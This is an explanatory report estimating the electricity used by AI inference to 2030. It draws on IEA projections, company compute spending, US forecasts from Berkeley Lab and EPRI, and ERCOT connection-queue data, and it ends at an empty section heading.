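# AI inference electricity demand to 2030 and the rebound effect of falling inference costs

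## What counts as AI inference electricity

AI inference means running a trained model to produce an output, such as a chatbot's answer, a generated image or the order of posts in a social media feed. Most of the electricity this takes is used in data centres. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that all data centres together used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, about 1.5 percent of the world's total, and expects them to use roughly twice as much in 2030.

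Over the same years, the electricity and money needed for a given AI task have fallen steeply. When a service gets cheaper, people use more of it, and the extra use offsets part of the saving or even exceeds it. Economists have long studied this rebound effect. In AI, it mainly affects inference, the computing that grows with each additional user and task. Testing for it requires an estimate of how much electricity inference uses, which no statistical agency reports.

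### Training, inference and the machines that run them

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers called parameters. During training, a computer processes large volumes of data and repeatedly adjusts the parameters until the model performs its task well. Inference applies the finished parameters to new input. It continues after training ends, for as long as anyone uses the model.

Language models read and write text in tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and average about three quarters of an English word. The model produces its output one token at a time, and each requires more computation, so a long answer uses more electricity than a short one. Developers also measure and price use in tokens.

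Most of this calculation runs on accelerators, chips built to do many arithmetic operations in parallel. The most common are graphics processing units (GPUs), mostly from Nvidia, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Servers that contain these chips are called accelerated servers. Conventional servers rely on ordinary central processors and handle email, databases, websites and some lighter AI work.

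Companies announce data centres in gigawatts (GW), which measure the rate at which equipment draws electricity, while statisticians report terawatt-hours (TWh), which measure the amount it uses over a period. A year has 8,760 hours, so equipment drawing 1 GW all year uses 8.76 TWh, but real equipment does not run at full power all year. *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, IEA, April 2026) lists 114 GW of installed data centre capacity for 2025. At full power all year, that capacity would have used about 1,000 TWh. It used 485 TWh, a capacity factor of 48 percent. Multiplying an average data centre's gigawatts by 8.76 therefore gives roughly double its actual annual electricity use.

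The other conversion is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the electricity a whole data centre uses divided by what its computing equipment uses. Of the 485 TWh used in 2025, 352 TWh went into servers, storage and networks. The remaining 133 TWh went mostly into cooling and power supply losses, which gives a world average PUE of 1.38. The best of the very large data centres run by companies such as Google and Microsoft reach 1.1 to 1.2, while older sites and those that companies run for their own use reach 1.5 to 1.7. Cooling accounts for most of that difference. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* (2025) puts cooling's share of electricity at about 7 percent in efficient large centres and over 30 percent in inefficient small ones. Any estimate that starts from the chip has to include this overhead before it can be compared with a total for data centres.

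### Data centres, AI data centres, accelerators, inference

Four quantities appear in public discussion as "AI's electricity use", and they differ several-fold.

The widest measure is the electricity used by all data centres, about 415 TWh in 2024 and 485 TWh in 2025, a rise of 17 percent. It covers everything that runs on their servers, including video streaming and online banking, but excludes cryptocurrency mining and users' phones and laptops. The IEA models these figures from server shipments, and other modellers get different results. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) compares the IEA's figure for 2025 with one of about 788 TWh, which the Energy Institute publishes from S&P Global's data. Cryptocurrency mining, which S&P Global includes, probably uses 150 to 200 TWh and so explains up to two thirds of the gap. The rest seems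 to come from method, since S&P Global works from installed capacity and an assumption about how heavily operators use it. That assumption has a large effect on the result. Raising the IEA's capacity factor from 48 to 60 percent would add about 120 TWh with no new servers. UNRIC's *UN Scientists*, a United Nations page on a study from the UN University, gives a lower figure of 448 TWh.

That total includes AI-focused data centres, the IEA's category for sites with large numbers of accelerated servers. Their electricity use grew 50 percent in a year to about 155 TWh in 2025, a third of the total and roughly 0.5 percent of the world's electricity. The category counts whole sites, so it includes their cooling, storage and conventional servers but excludes accelerators in ordinary data centres. It also combines training with inference. Newspapers often quote the figure as the electricity use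 of AI, which is a fair approximation, and sometimes as the electricity used by people's chatbot queries, which is wrong.

A still narrower measure is the electricity that accelerated servers themselves draw, wherever they are. Chip counts give a rough ceiling. The research group Epoch AI measures computing capacity in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia GPU. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's working stock at the end of 2025 was about 16 million H100-equivalents if chips take one quarter to go from sale to operation, and about 12 million if they take two. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes about 945 H100-equivalents per megawatt for a recent mix of Nvidia chips. At that efficiency, 16 million would draw about 17 GW, or just under 150 TWh over a full year at full load, before cooling. Actual use in 2025 was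 probably well below this, because the stock of computing power roughly tripled during the year. The result is roughly consistent with the IEA's 155 TWh for whole sites.

Inference is the smallest of the four and the only one without a published total. It does not fall entirely within the others, because some of it runs on conventional servers and some on phones, cars and factory equipment that no data centre total includes. The amount that falls outside looks small for now. The consultancy Deloitte predicts that in 2026 most AI computation will still take place in large data centres or on companies' own premises, on the same expensive chips.

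### Why nobody meters inference

An electricity meter records what a building or a rack of servers draws, whatever the servers are doing. Developers use the same accelerators to train models and to serve them, and can move chips from one job to the other. OpenAI is the only leading developer to have published its computing capacity over several years in units of power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports this capacity as about 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Each figure combines research, training and service to around a billion users. Epoch AI estimates a 90 percent chance that the figures cover only the computing equipment rather than whole facilities.

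Companies could supply the split from their records, but they seldom do. Several have published the electricity an average text prompt uses, but Spencer and Singh note that none of those companies has said how it will divide its planned capacity between training, text, video and agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human input). Google has disclosed that about half of its machine learning computing in 2025 served its cloud business. That half includes both business customers' use of Google's Gemini models and chips rented to outsiders, who may be training or serving their own models. Epoch AI uses indirect evidence like this to estimate that Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, accounted for 46 percent of Google's working accelerators, with a 90 percent interval from 32 to 67 percent.

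Estimates of AI electricity use can change a good deal depending on whether they count recommender systems, the models that choose posts and advertisements. Much of Meta's AI computing trains and runs these systems. Industry commentators put the share at 50 to 60 percent of its GPUs in mid-2025. Ranking a feed is inference under the IEA's definition, which covers predictions, classifications and decisions as well as generated text. But few people who ask how much electricity AI uses are thinking of Instagram's feed.

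Computing is also hard to attribute when one company runs another's models. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on its own servers, and this computing may equal up to a quarter of OpenAI's fleet. Epoch AI leaves it out of OpenAI's total, but counts such computing at cloud providers for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, because Anthropic pays for it. The five developers with the most computing power (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI laboratory and xAI) probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, so even complete disclosure by them would leave most of it unreported. Smaller developers, recommender systems, image and audio models, and firms running models that anyone can download make up the rest.

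### Estimates of inference's share

Spencer and Singh write that the balance of AI-related energy consumption has "shifted decisively from training to inference", but they give no percentage or method. According to another calculation in the same report, ten billion queries a day, about as many as all the world's internet searches, would use about 3.6 TWh a year at a generous average of 1 watt-hour each. That is barely 2 percent of what AI-focused data centres use. If inference does dominate, nearly all of its electricity must go to heavier work than short text answers: agents, long chains of reasoning, video, recommender systems and software that calls models in the background.

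Our World in Data also judges that inference probably dominates, because training Grok 4, a large model from xAI, took about 0.31 TWh, or 0.2 percent of the 155 TWh. This comparison is weaker than it looks because it leaves out the computing used in development before the final training run. Epoch AI notes that most of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went into research and experiments. The highest published figure for inference, roughly 80 to 90 percent of total energy consumption, may be too high for the same reason. It appears in CommBox's *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use*, a summary of the UN University study, beside training figures that cover only the single runs that produced GPT-3 and GPT-4.

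Company accounts include spending on experiments as well as final training runs. The table uses Epoch AI's compilation of spending at three developers and its estimate for OpenAI, and the percentages are calculated from those figures.

| Developer and period | Computing for research and training | Computing for inference | Inference share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | about 50% |
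| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% |

These numbers vary in quality. The most reliable are from MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that had to disclose their finances when they listed on the stock market in January 2026. They are also the least typical, because both companies had tiny revenues and release models for others to run, so other firms pay for much of the electricity used in the resulting inference. The Anthropic figures come from press reports of the company's own projections in December 2025. Epoch AI derived the inference part from a reported gross margin of 40 percent, assuming that the other 60 percent of the $4.5 billion in revenue was spent on delivering the service and that all of it went to computing, which gives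 $2.7 billion.

Spending is also an imperfect measure of electricity use, because the price of a chip-hour varies by contract and a busy chip draws more power than an idle one. Some inference is counted as "research and training", since developers run their models heavily to test them and to generate training data. This work is technically inference, but its electricity use does not vary with what customers pay.

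It is clearer that inference's share of AI computing is rising than how large that share is. OpenAI devoted a smaller share of its computing to research and development in 2025 than in 2024. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in a single quarter of 2026, which very likely raised its inference share, though no published account confirms this. Sacra, a private-company research firm, reports Anthropic's "compute and infrastructure" expense for the third quarter of 2026, but that item includes spending beyond serving customers. CCTV's *人工智能从“训练为主”转向“训练与推理并重”* (2026), a September report by China's state broadcaster drawing on the China Electricity Council, describes AI in China as moving from mostly training to an even weighting of training and inference.

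Market analysts disagree by years about when inference overtakes training. Deloitte puts inference at a third of AI computing in 2023, half in 2025 and about two thirds in 2026. McKinsey's *The future of AI workloads* projects that inference will pass training only by 2030, and ABI Research's *Inside the Fast-Rising AI Inference Market* (2026) only by 2033. Deloitte's figure for 2025 agrees with the estimate for OpenAI. The two later dates are hard to reconcile with that figure unless they count idle training capacity as well as capacity in use.

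If inference takes between 40 percent (Anthropic's figure) and 90 percent (the UN University's) of the 155 TWh used by AI-focused data centres, it used between 62 and 140 TWh in 2025. The leading developers spend unusually heavily on research, while many other operators only run models that others have trained, so the developers' accounts probably understate inference's share of all AI computing. A reasonable estimate for 2025 is a half to two thirds, or roughly 80 to 100 TWh, which is about 0.3 percent of the world's electricity. This assumes that energy divides between training and inference in the same way as computing and spending do.

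## How the International Energy Agency projects demand to 2030

The IEA's central projection is that the world's data centres will use about 950 TWh of electricity in 2030, roughly 3 percent of global use and almost double the 485 TWh of 2025. The agency calculates this from the number of servers the industry expects to ship and the electricity they will use. The number of questions people ask chatbots affects the projection only indirectly, through the industry's forecast of server sales.

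### From server shipments to terawatt-hours

Servers account for about 60 percent of the electricity used in a modern data centre, and their shipments are easier to count than activity inside the buildings. Spencer and Singh describe a model that uses IT industry shipment data, mainly from the research firm Omdia, for past years and about five years ahead. The most important input is the annual number of accelerators, because the servers that contain them draw so much power. The power density of AI servers rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025. By 2027, a single rack the size of a large refrigerator could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households.

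The capacity added in a year, in gigawatts, is the number of servers shipped multiplied by the power each can draw. Operators retire old servers, so the stock at any time consists of the last several years' shipments. If they keep servers longer, the stock is larger and contains more old, inefficient machines.

How much of its maximum power that stock draws depends on utilisation, which the IEA defines as the share of available computing resources in active use over a period. Electricity use does not fall in proportion to utilisation, because an idle server still draws power. As an approximation, a server's average draw as a share of its maximum is:

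idle share + (1 − idle share) × utilisation

A server that draws 20 percent of its maximum power when idle and is busy 40 percent of the time averages 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4, or 52 percent, of that maximum. Multiplying the average draw in gigawatts by PUE and by 8.76 gives the whole site's annual electricity use in terawatt-hours.

Under this method, a new chip that does twice the work of an old one for the same power does not change projected electricity use. The projection falls only if buyers respond by ordering fewer chips, or if sites waste less on cooling. In the IEA's central projection, accelerator shipments in 2030 are 2.2 times those of 2025. The performance per watt of leading chips has risen 30 to 40 percent a year. If that continued, and each accelerator drew the same power as today, the chips shipped in 2030 would have eight to twelve times the computing capacity of those shipped in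 2025. The IEA notes that the gains are slowing, so the multiple may be lower. Even so, the projection already assumes that demand for computing will grow much faster than chips improve.

### A worked example

In the central projection, the industry adds around 20 GW of accelerated servers a year by 2030, not counting cooling and conventional servers. The other values in this example are illustrative assumptions, not the IEA's parameters.

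| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerated servers shipped in one year | 20 GW of rated power (IEA) | 20 GW |
| Average draw of the servers | half of rated power, close to the 52 percent above | 10 GW |
| Average draw of the whole site | PUE of 1.2, typical of efficient large centres | 12 GW |
| Electricity over a year | 8,760 hours | about 105 TWh |

One year's shipments at the 2030 rate would thus use about two thirds as much electricity as all AI-focused data centres did in 2025.

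To estimate the whole stock in 2030, the example assumes that annual shipments rise steadily from 2025 and that equipment stays in service for five years. If each accelerator draws the same power throughout, a 2.2-fold rise to 20 GW in 2030 implies shipments of about 9 GW in 2025. The working stock then averages about 72 GW during 2030. Its servers use about 320 TWh that year, and their sites use about 380 TWh in total.

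In April 2025 the IEA projected that electricity use by accelerated servers would grow 30 percent a year from 2024 to 2030 and make up almost half of the total increase of 530 TWh. This implies about 65 TWh in 2024 and about 315 TWh in 2030, close to the 320 TWh estimate. The agreement is partly luck, because the estimate changes a good deal with each assumption. If servers averaged 60 percent of rated power, the sites would use about 460 TWh. A four-year life would give about 330 TWh, and a PUE of 1.4 about 445 TWh. If each accelerator drew 50 percent more power by 2030, shipments in 2025 would have been only 6 GW, and the total would be about 340 TWh.

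The IEA projects that AI-focused data centres will use about 465 TWh of electricity in 2030, more than in the example. The example leaves out the conventional servers, storage and networks at those sites, which must account for part of the difference.

### The central figures, April 2025 to November 2026

The IEA has published three central projections of data centre electricity use in 2030. In April 2025 it projected about 945 TWh, up from 415 TWh in 2024, or growth of 15 percent a year. In April 2026 Spencer and Singh projected about 950 TWh. Use in 2025 had grown in line with the earlier projection, and the new figure implied growth of just over 14 percent a year after that. The agency's annual *World Energy Outlook* followed on 19 November 2026. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reports its projection as roughly 1,000 TWh under the Stated Policies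 Scenario.

The label is new, since both April reports call their central projection the Base Case. Evans (2026), in *IEA*, an article for the climate news site Carbon Brief, explains that the Stated Policies Scenario covers the whole energy system and includes firmly developed government policies, even those not yet in force. This difference is unlikely to account for an extra 50 TWh, because whether a government carries out a planned energy policy affects which power stations supply a data centre much more than how many servers manufacturers ship by 2030. The two scenarios also gave similar results a year earlier. Data centres and AI made up less than 10 percent of the growth in global electricity demand in the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025), and slightly less than 10 percent in the Base Case of April 2026.

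A small upward revision, or rounding, is a better explanation. Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, gives "approximately 1,000 terawatt-hours" and calls this double the current level. Twice the 2025 figure is 970 TWh, which rounds to 1,000. Kitson mentions no revision, and Evans reports that the Outlook's main scenarios changed little from the year before. The central figure has risen by at most about 6 percent in nineteen months, while the largest technology companies announced very large increases in spending.

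### AI-focused data centres

The IEA projects that electricity demand from AI-focused data centres will triple from about 155 TWh in 2025 to about 465 TWh in 2030, growing 25 percent a year. Demand from all other data centres is projected to grow 8 percent a year, from about 330 to 485 TWh. AI-focused sites therefore account for two thirds of the total increase.

PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to ‘more than double’ by 2030* reported that the previous year's edition, from April 2025, projected the electricity demand of AI-optimised data centres to more than quadruple by 2030. That sounds steeper than the later projection, but the two are consistent because the earlier one starts from 2024 instead of 2025. Growth of 50 percent in 2025 implies demand of about 103 TWh in 2024, and the 465 TWh projected for 2030 is 4.5 times that.

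The projected growth of 25 percent a year is half the rate at which electricity use at AI-focused sites grew in 2025. If their use kept growing at 50 percent a year, it would reach almost 1,200 TWh in 2030, more than the IEA projects for all data centres. Two more years at that rate would bring it to about 350 TWh in 2027, and growth would then have to drop to 10 percent a year to match the projection. The IEA's central figure therefore depends on a sharp slowdown that had not begun in 2025.

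### The four cases

The IEA presents three sensitivity cases alongside its Base Case and assigns them no probabilities. The table gives their results as published in April 2025. The IEA stated their 2035 values directly, but several other entries are derived from its statements.

| Case | Data centres in 2030 | Data centres in 2035 | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off | about 1,250 TWh (three times 2024) | over 1,700 TWh | faster AI adoption, and supply bottlenecks that ease |
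| Base | 945 TWh | about 1,200 TWh (derived from Lift-Off) | central view of AI demand, investment and bottlenecks |
| High Efficiency | about 800 TWh (if the 2035 saving arrives by 2030) | about 970 TWh | faster gains in software, hardware and buildings |
| Headwinds | about 700 TWh (if use is flat after 2030) | about 700 TWh | slower AI adoption, delays and tighter finance |

The Lift-Off Case requires both that people and companies adopt AI faster than in the Base Case and that manufacturers, grid operators and regulators make it possible to build the extra data centres. Strong demand alone would lengthen the queues for chips and grid connections. In 2035, data centres in this case use around 45 percent more electricity than in the Base Case and account for about 4.4 percent of the world's electricity use.

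The IEA's Headwinds Case assumes that AI companies struggle to earn enough from their products, investment falls, and local limits on electricity supply delay construction. Higher interest rates or trade restrictions could have similar effects. The stock of equipment stops growing after 2030, but use of AI and other digital services still rises every year because newer machines do more with the same electricity. The IEA compares this to the early 2010s, when efficiency gains offset most of the growth in use.

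The IEA's High Efficiency case bears most directly on the rebound effect. It assumes the same demand for AI and digital services as the Base Case, but meets it with over 15 percent less electricity through smaller models, better chips and more computing on users' own devices. Holding demand fixed assumes zero rebound, meaning that the efficiency gains do not themselves lead people to use more AI. Spencer and Singh write elsewhere that efficiency gains are fuelling wider adoption, and they name the Jevons paradox. If they are right, the measures in the High Efficiency case would save less electricity than the IEA projects.

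In April 2026 the IEA kept the four cases but revised some of their paths. Lift-Off is now closer to the Base Case in the near term. High Efficiency and Headwinds are largely unchanged, but they separate from the Base Case somewhat later because investment is strong and energy-intensive uses such as agents are spreading. The 2030 values in the table are therefore probably too far apart. The range widens after 2030, when the IEA sees possible higher demand.

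### Why the IEA held its Base Case in April 2026

Spencer and Singh conclude that physical and financial limits balance the trends that "would appear to point to an upward revision" of the projection. The largest cloud companies and the "neo-clouds", newer firms that mainly rent out AI chips, announced capital expenditure of about $715 billion for 2026, an increase of 75 percent. Building every planned data centre would at least double the world's installed capacity. At least 37 American states offered data centres tax incentives, and the European Commission aimed to triple the EU's capacity within five to seven years.

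Spending is an imperfect guide to electricity use. The IEA puts the cost of a cutting-edge AI data centre at $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, including computing equipment. At that price, the record $715 billion budget buys 14 to 18 GW. In the worked example, the Base Case needs about 11 GW of new accelerated servers in 2026, or 13 GW with cooling and power losses. The budget would therefore buy only somewhat more capacity than the Base Case requires, although other companies, including many in China, are building too. Rising component prices also reduce the amount of computing each dollar buys.

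Prices have risen most for memory, about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, while stocks fell from almost four months' supply to about three weeks'. AI chips depend on high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips that feed data to a processor very quickly. Leading GPU systems contained less than 150 gigabytes of it in 2023 and should contain more than 1,000 by 2027. Each gigabyte takes three times as much factory capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. A new chip factory takes about two years to start production, so the shortage could last until at least late 2027. Analysts cited by Spencer and Singh estimate that current production can support at most about 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027.

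The 2026 conflict in the Middle East has also disrupted the supply of helium, which chip factories use to cool their equipment. Nothing else works as well for the most advanced chips. Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium until the conflict damaged its plants and partly closed the Strait of Hormuz. South Korea and Taiwan, which make most advanced chips, had bought more than half of their helium from the Gulf. Manufacturers have so far relied on stocks and other suppliers.

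Spencer and Singh describe the 25 GW limit as broadly in line with the Base Case, but the Base Case reaches only about 20 GW a year by 2030. If manufacturers shipped 25 GW every year from 2026, the sites in the worked example would use about 615 TWh in 2030 instead of 380 TWh. The limit also applies only until new factories open. The memory shortage is therefore a good reason to doubt a surge in 2026 and 2027 but a weak reason to keep the 2030 figure low.

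Electrical equipment and grid connections have longer lead times, so they matter more for 2030.

| Equipment or connection | Typical wait (Spencer and Singh) |
|---|---|
| Transformers | two to three years |
| Gas turbines | about five years |
| Grid connection | up to five to ten years in many places |

A developer who orders a gas turbine in 2026 may not receive it until 2031, and orders rose 70 percent in 2025. Building a power plant on site avoids the wait for a grid connection but often requires the same scarce turbines. To supply a data centre reliably from its own gas plant, a developer must install 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than the centre needs. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas plants to power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. Local opposition also blocked or delayed 20 American projects worth $98 billion in the second quarter of 2025.

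These delays are worse because growth is concentrated in a few places, and spare transformers or open grid connections elsewhere don't help a developer in Virginia. The IEA's April 2025 projection put nearly 80 percent of the increase in demand to 2030 in the United States and China, and within the United States a few states take most of the new capacity.

Finance is the limit that could change fastest, in either direction. The Base Case implies $3.9 trillion of investment in data centres between 2026 and 2030. The largest cloud companies used to pay for construction out of their earnings, but their 2026 budgets will absorb almost all the cash their businesses generate. AI companies issued about $200 billion of debt in 2025. Investors grew more cautious from the second half of that year, and by February 2026 the neo-clouds had lost almost all the stock market value they had gained since March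 2025. If lenders lost confidence, construction could slow within a year or two, well before the turbine shortage ended.

These limits justify scepticism about the Lift-Off Case by 2030. They give weaker support for the exact level of the Base Case, because most of them would allow somewhat more growth than it contains. The 2030 figure also depends on chips that the industry had not yet ordered in 2026, and on how much utilisation rises when chips are scarce. Operators who cannot buy more servers have a strong incentive to run their existing ones harder, which raises electricity use without new shipments. The Base Case figure for 2030 could therefore plausibly be 10 or 20 percent too low even if every bottleneck lasts as long as the IEA expects.

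### Inference in 2030

The IEA does not divide its 2030 projection between training and inference. If inference's share of the 465 TWh projected for AI-focused data centres were 40 to 90 percent, the widest range for 2025, it would use 185 to 420 TWh. At the more likely 2025 share of a half to two thirds, it would use 230 to 310 TWh.

Inference has been taking a growing part of AI computing, so its 2025 share is probably too low for 2030. Raising the upper end to three quarters allows modestly for that trend and gives a working range of about 230 to 350 TWh. That would be 0.7 to 1.1 percent of the world's electricity in 2030, compared with about 0.3 percent in 2025. If inference kept its present share, its electricity use would triple along with the total.

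This range reflects uncertainty only about inference's share, but the total is just as uncertain. If the whole difference between the IEA's cases fell on AI-focused sites, these would use about 220 TWh in Headwinds and 765 TWh in Lift-Off in 2030, based on the values published in April 2025. If inference accounted for half to three quarters of those totals, it would use 110 to 570 TWh. The lower end is barely above the 80 to 100 TWh of 2025, while the upper end is more than all the world's data centres used that year.

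The direction of some of the error is known. The range leaves out inference outside AI-focused sites, and counting it would raise the estimate. Spencer and Singh expect AI in vehicles, factories and household devices to move some electricity demand outside data centres, although they consider the amount uncertain. Excluding the conventional servers and storage inside AI-focused sites, which work partly on other tasks, would lower the estimate.

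## Why other forecasts differ

The IEA's central figure of 950 TWh covers the whole world. Most other detailed forecasts cover only the United States, which has more data centres than any other country. Their figures for 2030 range from about 380 to 843 TWh. Forecasters disagree about how much equipment companies will install. They also start from different evidence: chips sold, buildings announced, money spent, growth in computing, or growth in the economy.

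### Counting chips and servers

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research laboratory, counts equipment much as the IEA does. Its December 2024 report started from US data center use of 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4 percent of the country's electricity (Congressional Research Service, *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption*, 2026). It projected that this share would reach 6.7 to 12 percent in 2028, or at most 580 TWh (RTO Insider, *Berkeley Lab*).

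The *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) updated the earlier work and extended it to 2030. In its Reference Case, data center electricity use rises from 192 TWh in 2024 to 649 TWh in 2030, which would be 11.8 percent of US electricity. Setting every uncertain assumption to its lowest or highest value at once gives a range of 521 to 843 TWh.

They start from forecasts by the market research firm IDC, in which yearly accelerator shipments grow from 7 million in 2024 to 19 million in 2030. They assume that an accelerated server lasts five years, and they estimate its average power from its rated power, workload and idle power draw. They expect little efficiency gain per machine. The rated power of servers with the newest chips stays almost constant after 2026, and PUE at AI sites falls only from 1.145 to 1.136.

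Assumptions about inference servers have the largest effect on the forecast by Smith and colleagues. Companies install enough of these servers for the busiest hour, so many do little for the rest of the day. Smith and colleagues previously assumed that inference servers run at 40 percent of their computing capacity on average. On the advice of industry experts, they now assume 20 percent in 2030, compared with 80 percent for training servers, but they found no measurements to confirm either figure. Raising both the utilisation and the idle power of inference servers to 30 percent adds 133 TWh to the forecast, while assuming a four-year server life removes 59 TWh and assuming 15 percent fewer accelerators removes 71 TWh.

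The same report's figures give a rough estimate of US inference demand. AI servers use 55 percent of the 649 TWh, and Smith and colleagues attribute about 80 percent of AI server power in 2030 to inference, up from 65 percent in 2024. If that 80 percent is a share of electricity, inference servers and their cooling would use about 325 TWh. If it is a share of installed capacity, the figure falls to about 255 TWh because inference servers have lower utilisation. Either figure, for the US alone, is within the 230 to 350 TWh that the IEA's projection implies for the whole world.

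In April 2025 the IEA projected that US data centres would use only about 430 TWh in 2030. Smith and colleagues attribute their higher figure to newer shipment forecasts, based on data up to November 2025. Newer data cannot be the whole explanation, because the IEA revisited its projection in April 2026 and hardly changed the global total. Smith and colleagues also make no separate allowance for grid delays or new regulation. They assign all custom AI chips, such as Google's TPUs, to the United States because no data show how many go abroad.

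### Counting announced projects

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI, 2026), which does research for the electricity industry, counts the US data centres under construction or planned and assumes that a certain share of them will be running by 2030.

| Scenario | Under construction | Advanced planning | Early planning | Result in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | most | 25% | none | about 380 TWh, 9% of US electricity |
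| Medium | all | 75% | 10% | 13% of US electricity |
| High | all | all | 30% | about 790 TWh, 17% of US electricity |

Chip efficiency has little effect on this calculation. Operators fill a building planned for 300 megawatts with whatever chips are current, so better chips mainly increase how much computing the building delivers. In E&E News' *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*, EPRI's Tom Wilson says a much more efficient server would have to spread very quickly to affect power demand by 2028.

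The 2026 figures are about 60 percent higher than EPRI's 2024 forecast, mainly because companies announced so many projects in the 18 months between the two. In 2024, EPRI's highest scenario for 2030 was 9 percent of US electricity, which is now the lowest.

Forecasts in gigawatts can measure different things. EPRI also gives its 2030 range as 45 to 94 GW, which is close to average draw, since 94 GW all year would be about 820 TWh. In the Berkeley Lab forecast, Smith and colleagues convert 649 TWh into 148 GW of grid connection capacity, of which data centres use only about half on average. Their forecast is therefore more than 50 percent above EPRI's highest scenario in gigawatts but 18 percent below it in terawatt-hours.

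### Why connection requests overstate demand

Grid connection requests are often the earliest public sign of a planned data centre, and the least reliable. The clearest example is Texas, where the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid for most of the state. Latitude Media's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* reports 63 GW of requests from large users at the end of 2024 and 226 GW in November 2025. ERCOT (2026) counted about 410 GW in March 2026. By June the total was 474 GW, about 90 percent of it for data centres, according to *ERCOT Update* (Vegas, 2026), a presentation by ERCOT's chief executive to state senators. In April 2026, ERCOT gave the record for electricity demand across its whole grid as 85.5 GW, set in August 2023.

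Very little of the requested load is running. In spring 2026 ERCOT observed 5.9 GW of large loads in operation, and another 3.2 GW had permission to start. S&P Global (2026) forecasts a total of 13.5 GW for Texas data centres in 2026, about 3 percent of what data centres have requested.

Some of the excess comes from duplicate requests. A developer can apply at several sites and build at only one, and Energy Central's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* describes many requests as probable "phantom" loads of this kind. Many others are at a very early stage, and 321 GW of the requests pending in spring 2026 had no engineering studies behind them. Developers also request the most power a site might ever draw, including spare capacity for failures and maintenance, and a site takes several years to fill once it opens.

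Keeping a place in the grid connection queue costs little compared with building a data centre. For its first batch study, which assesses many projects together, ERCOT requires security of $50,000 per megawatt. That is about 0.1 percent of the IEA's estimated cost of an advanced AI data centre, $40 million to $50 million per megawatt. ERCOT also checks a sample of applicants for documents such as equipment orders and land agreements, which are harder to produce for a speculative project. About 205 GW was eligible for the study in late July 2026, still more than twice the record peak demand.

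The queue has distorted official forecasts too. ERCOT had to build its 2026 long-term forecast from data that local grid companies supplied, which produced a peak of 278 GW in 2029 and 368 GW in 2032. ERCOT acknowledged that few stakeholders found the 2032 figure credible. Utility Dive quotes ERCOT's chief executive, Pablo Vegas, as saying he believes the forecast is "higher than expected future load growth".

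ERCOT's *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026) offered the state regulator two ways to correct the forecast. The regulator could scale it by the share of large computing loads that had started up as expected by March 2026, or count only the loads that the batch study classed as mature. It chose the batch study in June. The first option would have measured the forecast's bias directly, whereas the batch study measures how prepared each project is, and a well-prepared project can still lose its customer or financing.

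The correction was delayed in August 2026, when Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre in the queue and ERCOT postponed the batch study (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). The research firm BloombergNEF estimated that the audit could delay 49.8 GW of data centre load (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). ERCOT aimed to finish the audit by December, and the pause could also affect its next long-term forecast (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*).

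### Spending, power deals and computing trends

Banks tend to base their forecasts on investment and construction plans. Goldman Sachs forecast in February 2025 that global data centre power demand would be 165 percent higher in 2030 than in 2023, with about 122 GW of capacity in place. A year earlier, its analysts had argued that the efficiency gains that kept consumption flat in the 2010s had slowed since 2020. BloombergNEF forecast in December 2025 that US data centres would need 106 GW in 2035, 36 percent more than it had forecast seven months before.

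Chip spending is a poor guide to electricity demand when the chips change. Smith and colleagues compared successive editions of IDC's chip data and found that the newest forecasts of units shipped in 2030 were up to half lower than earlier ones. But IDC's revenue projections rose substantially over the second half of 2025, because buyers were moving to fewer, more powerful and more expensive chips. A forecaster relying on revenue would have raised the electricity estimate, while one relying on unit counts would have cut it. The right adjustment depends on how much power each chip uses.

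Electricity contracts are a weak guide to demand in 2030, although they look firmer than budgets. Spencer and Singh count 45 GW of agreements between data centre companies and developers of small modular reactors, a compact type of nuclear plant, at the end of 2025, up from 25 GW a year earlier, but the first of these reactors should start only around 2030. Technology companies' contracts for renewable power equal almost half of the sector's current consumption, and many of those contracts therefore match existing demand.

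*Scaling Intelligence* (EPRI and Epoch AI, 2025) extrapolates computing trends. It projects that by 2030 the power capacity of US AI will grow from about 5 GW to more than 50 GW, and the largest single training run will need 4 to 16 GW. The computation in leading training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year. Better chips and longer runs absorb part of that growth, but the power needed has still more than doubled each year. Small differences in growth rates compound quickly. Over five years, a difference of only about 1.3-fold in the annual growth factor produces the fourfold gap between 4 and 16 GW. The method depends more on training than on inference because the largest training runs supply its best data.

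### Economic models

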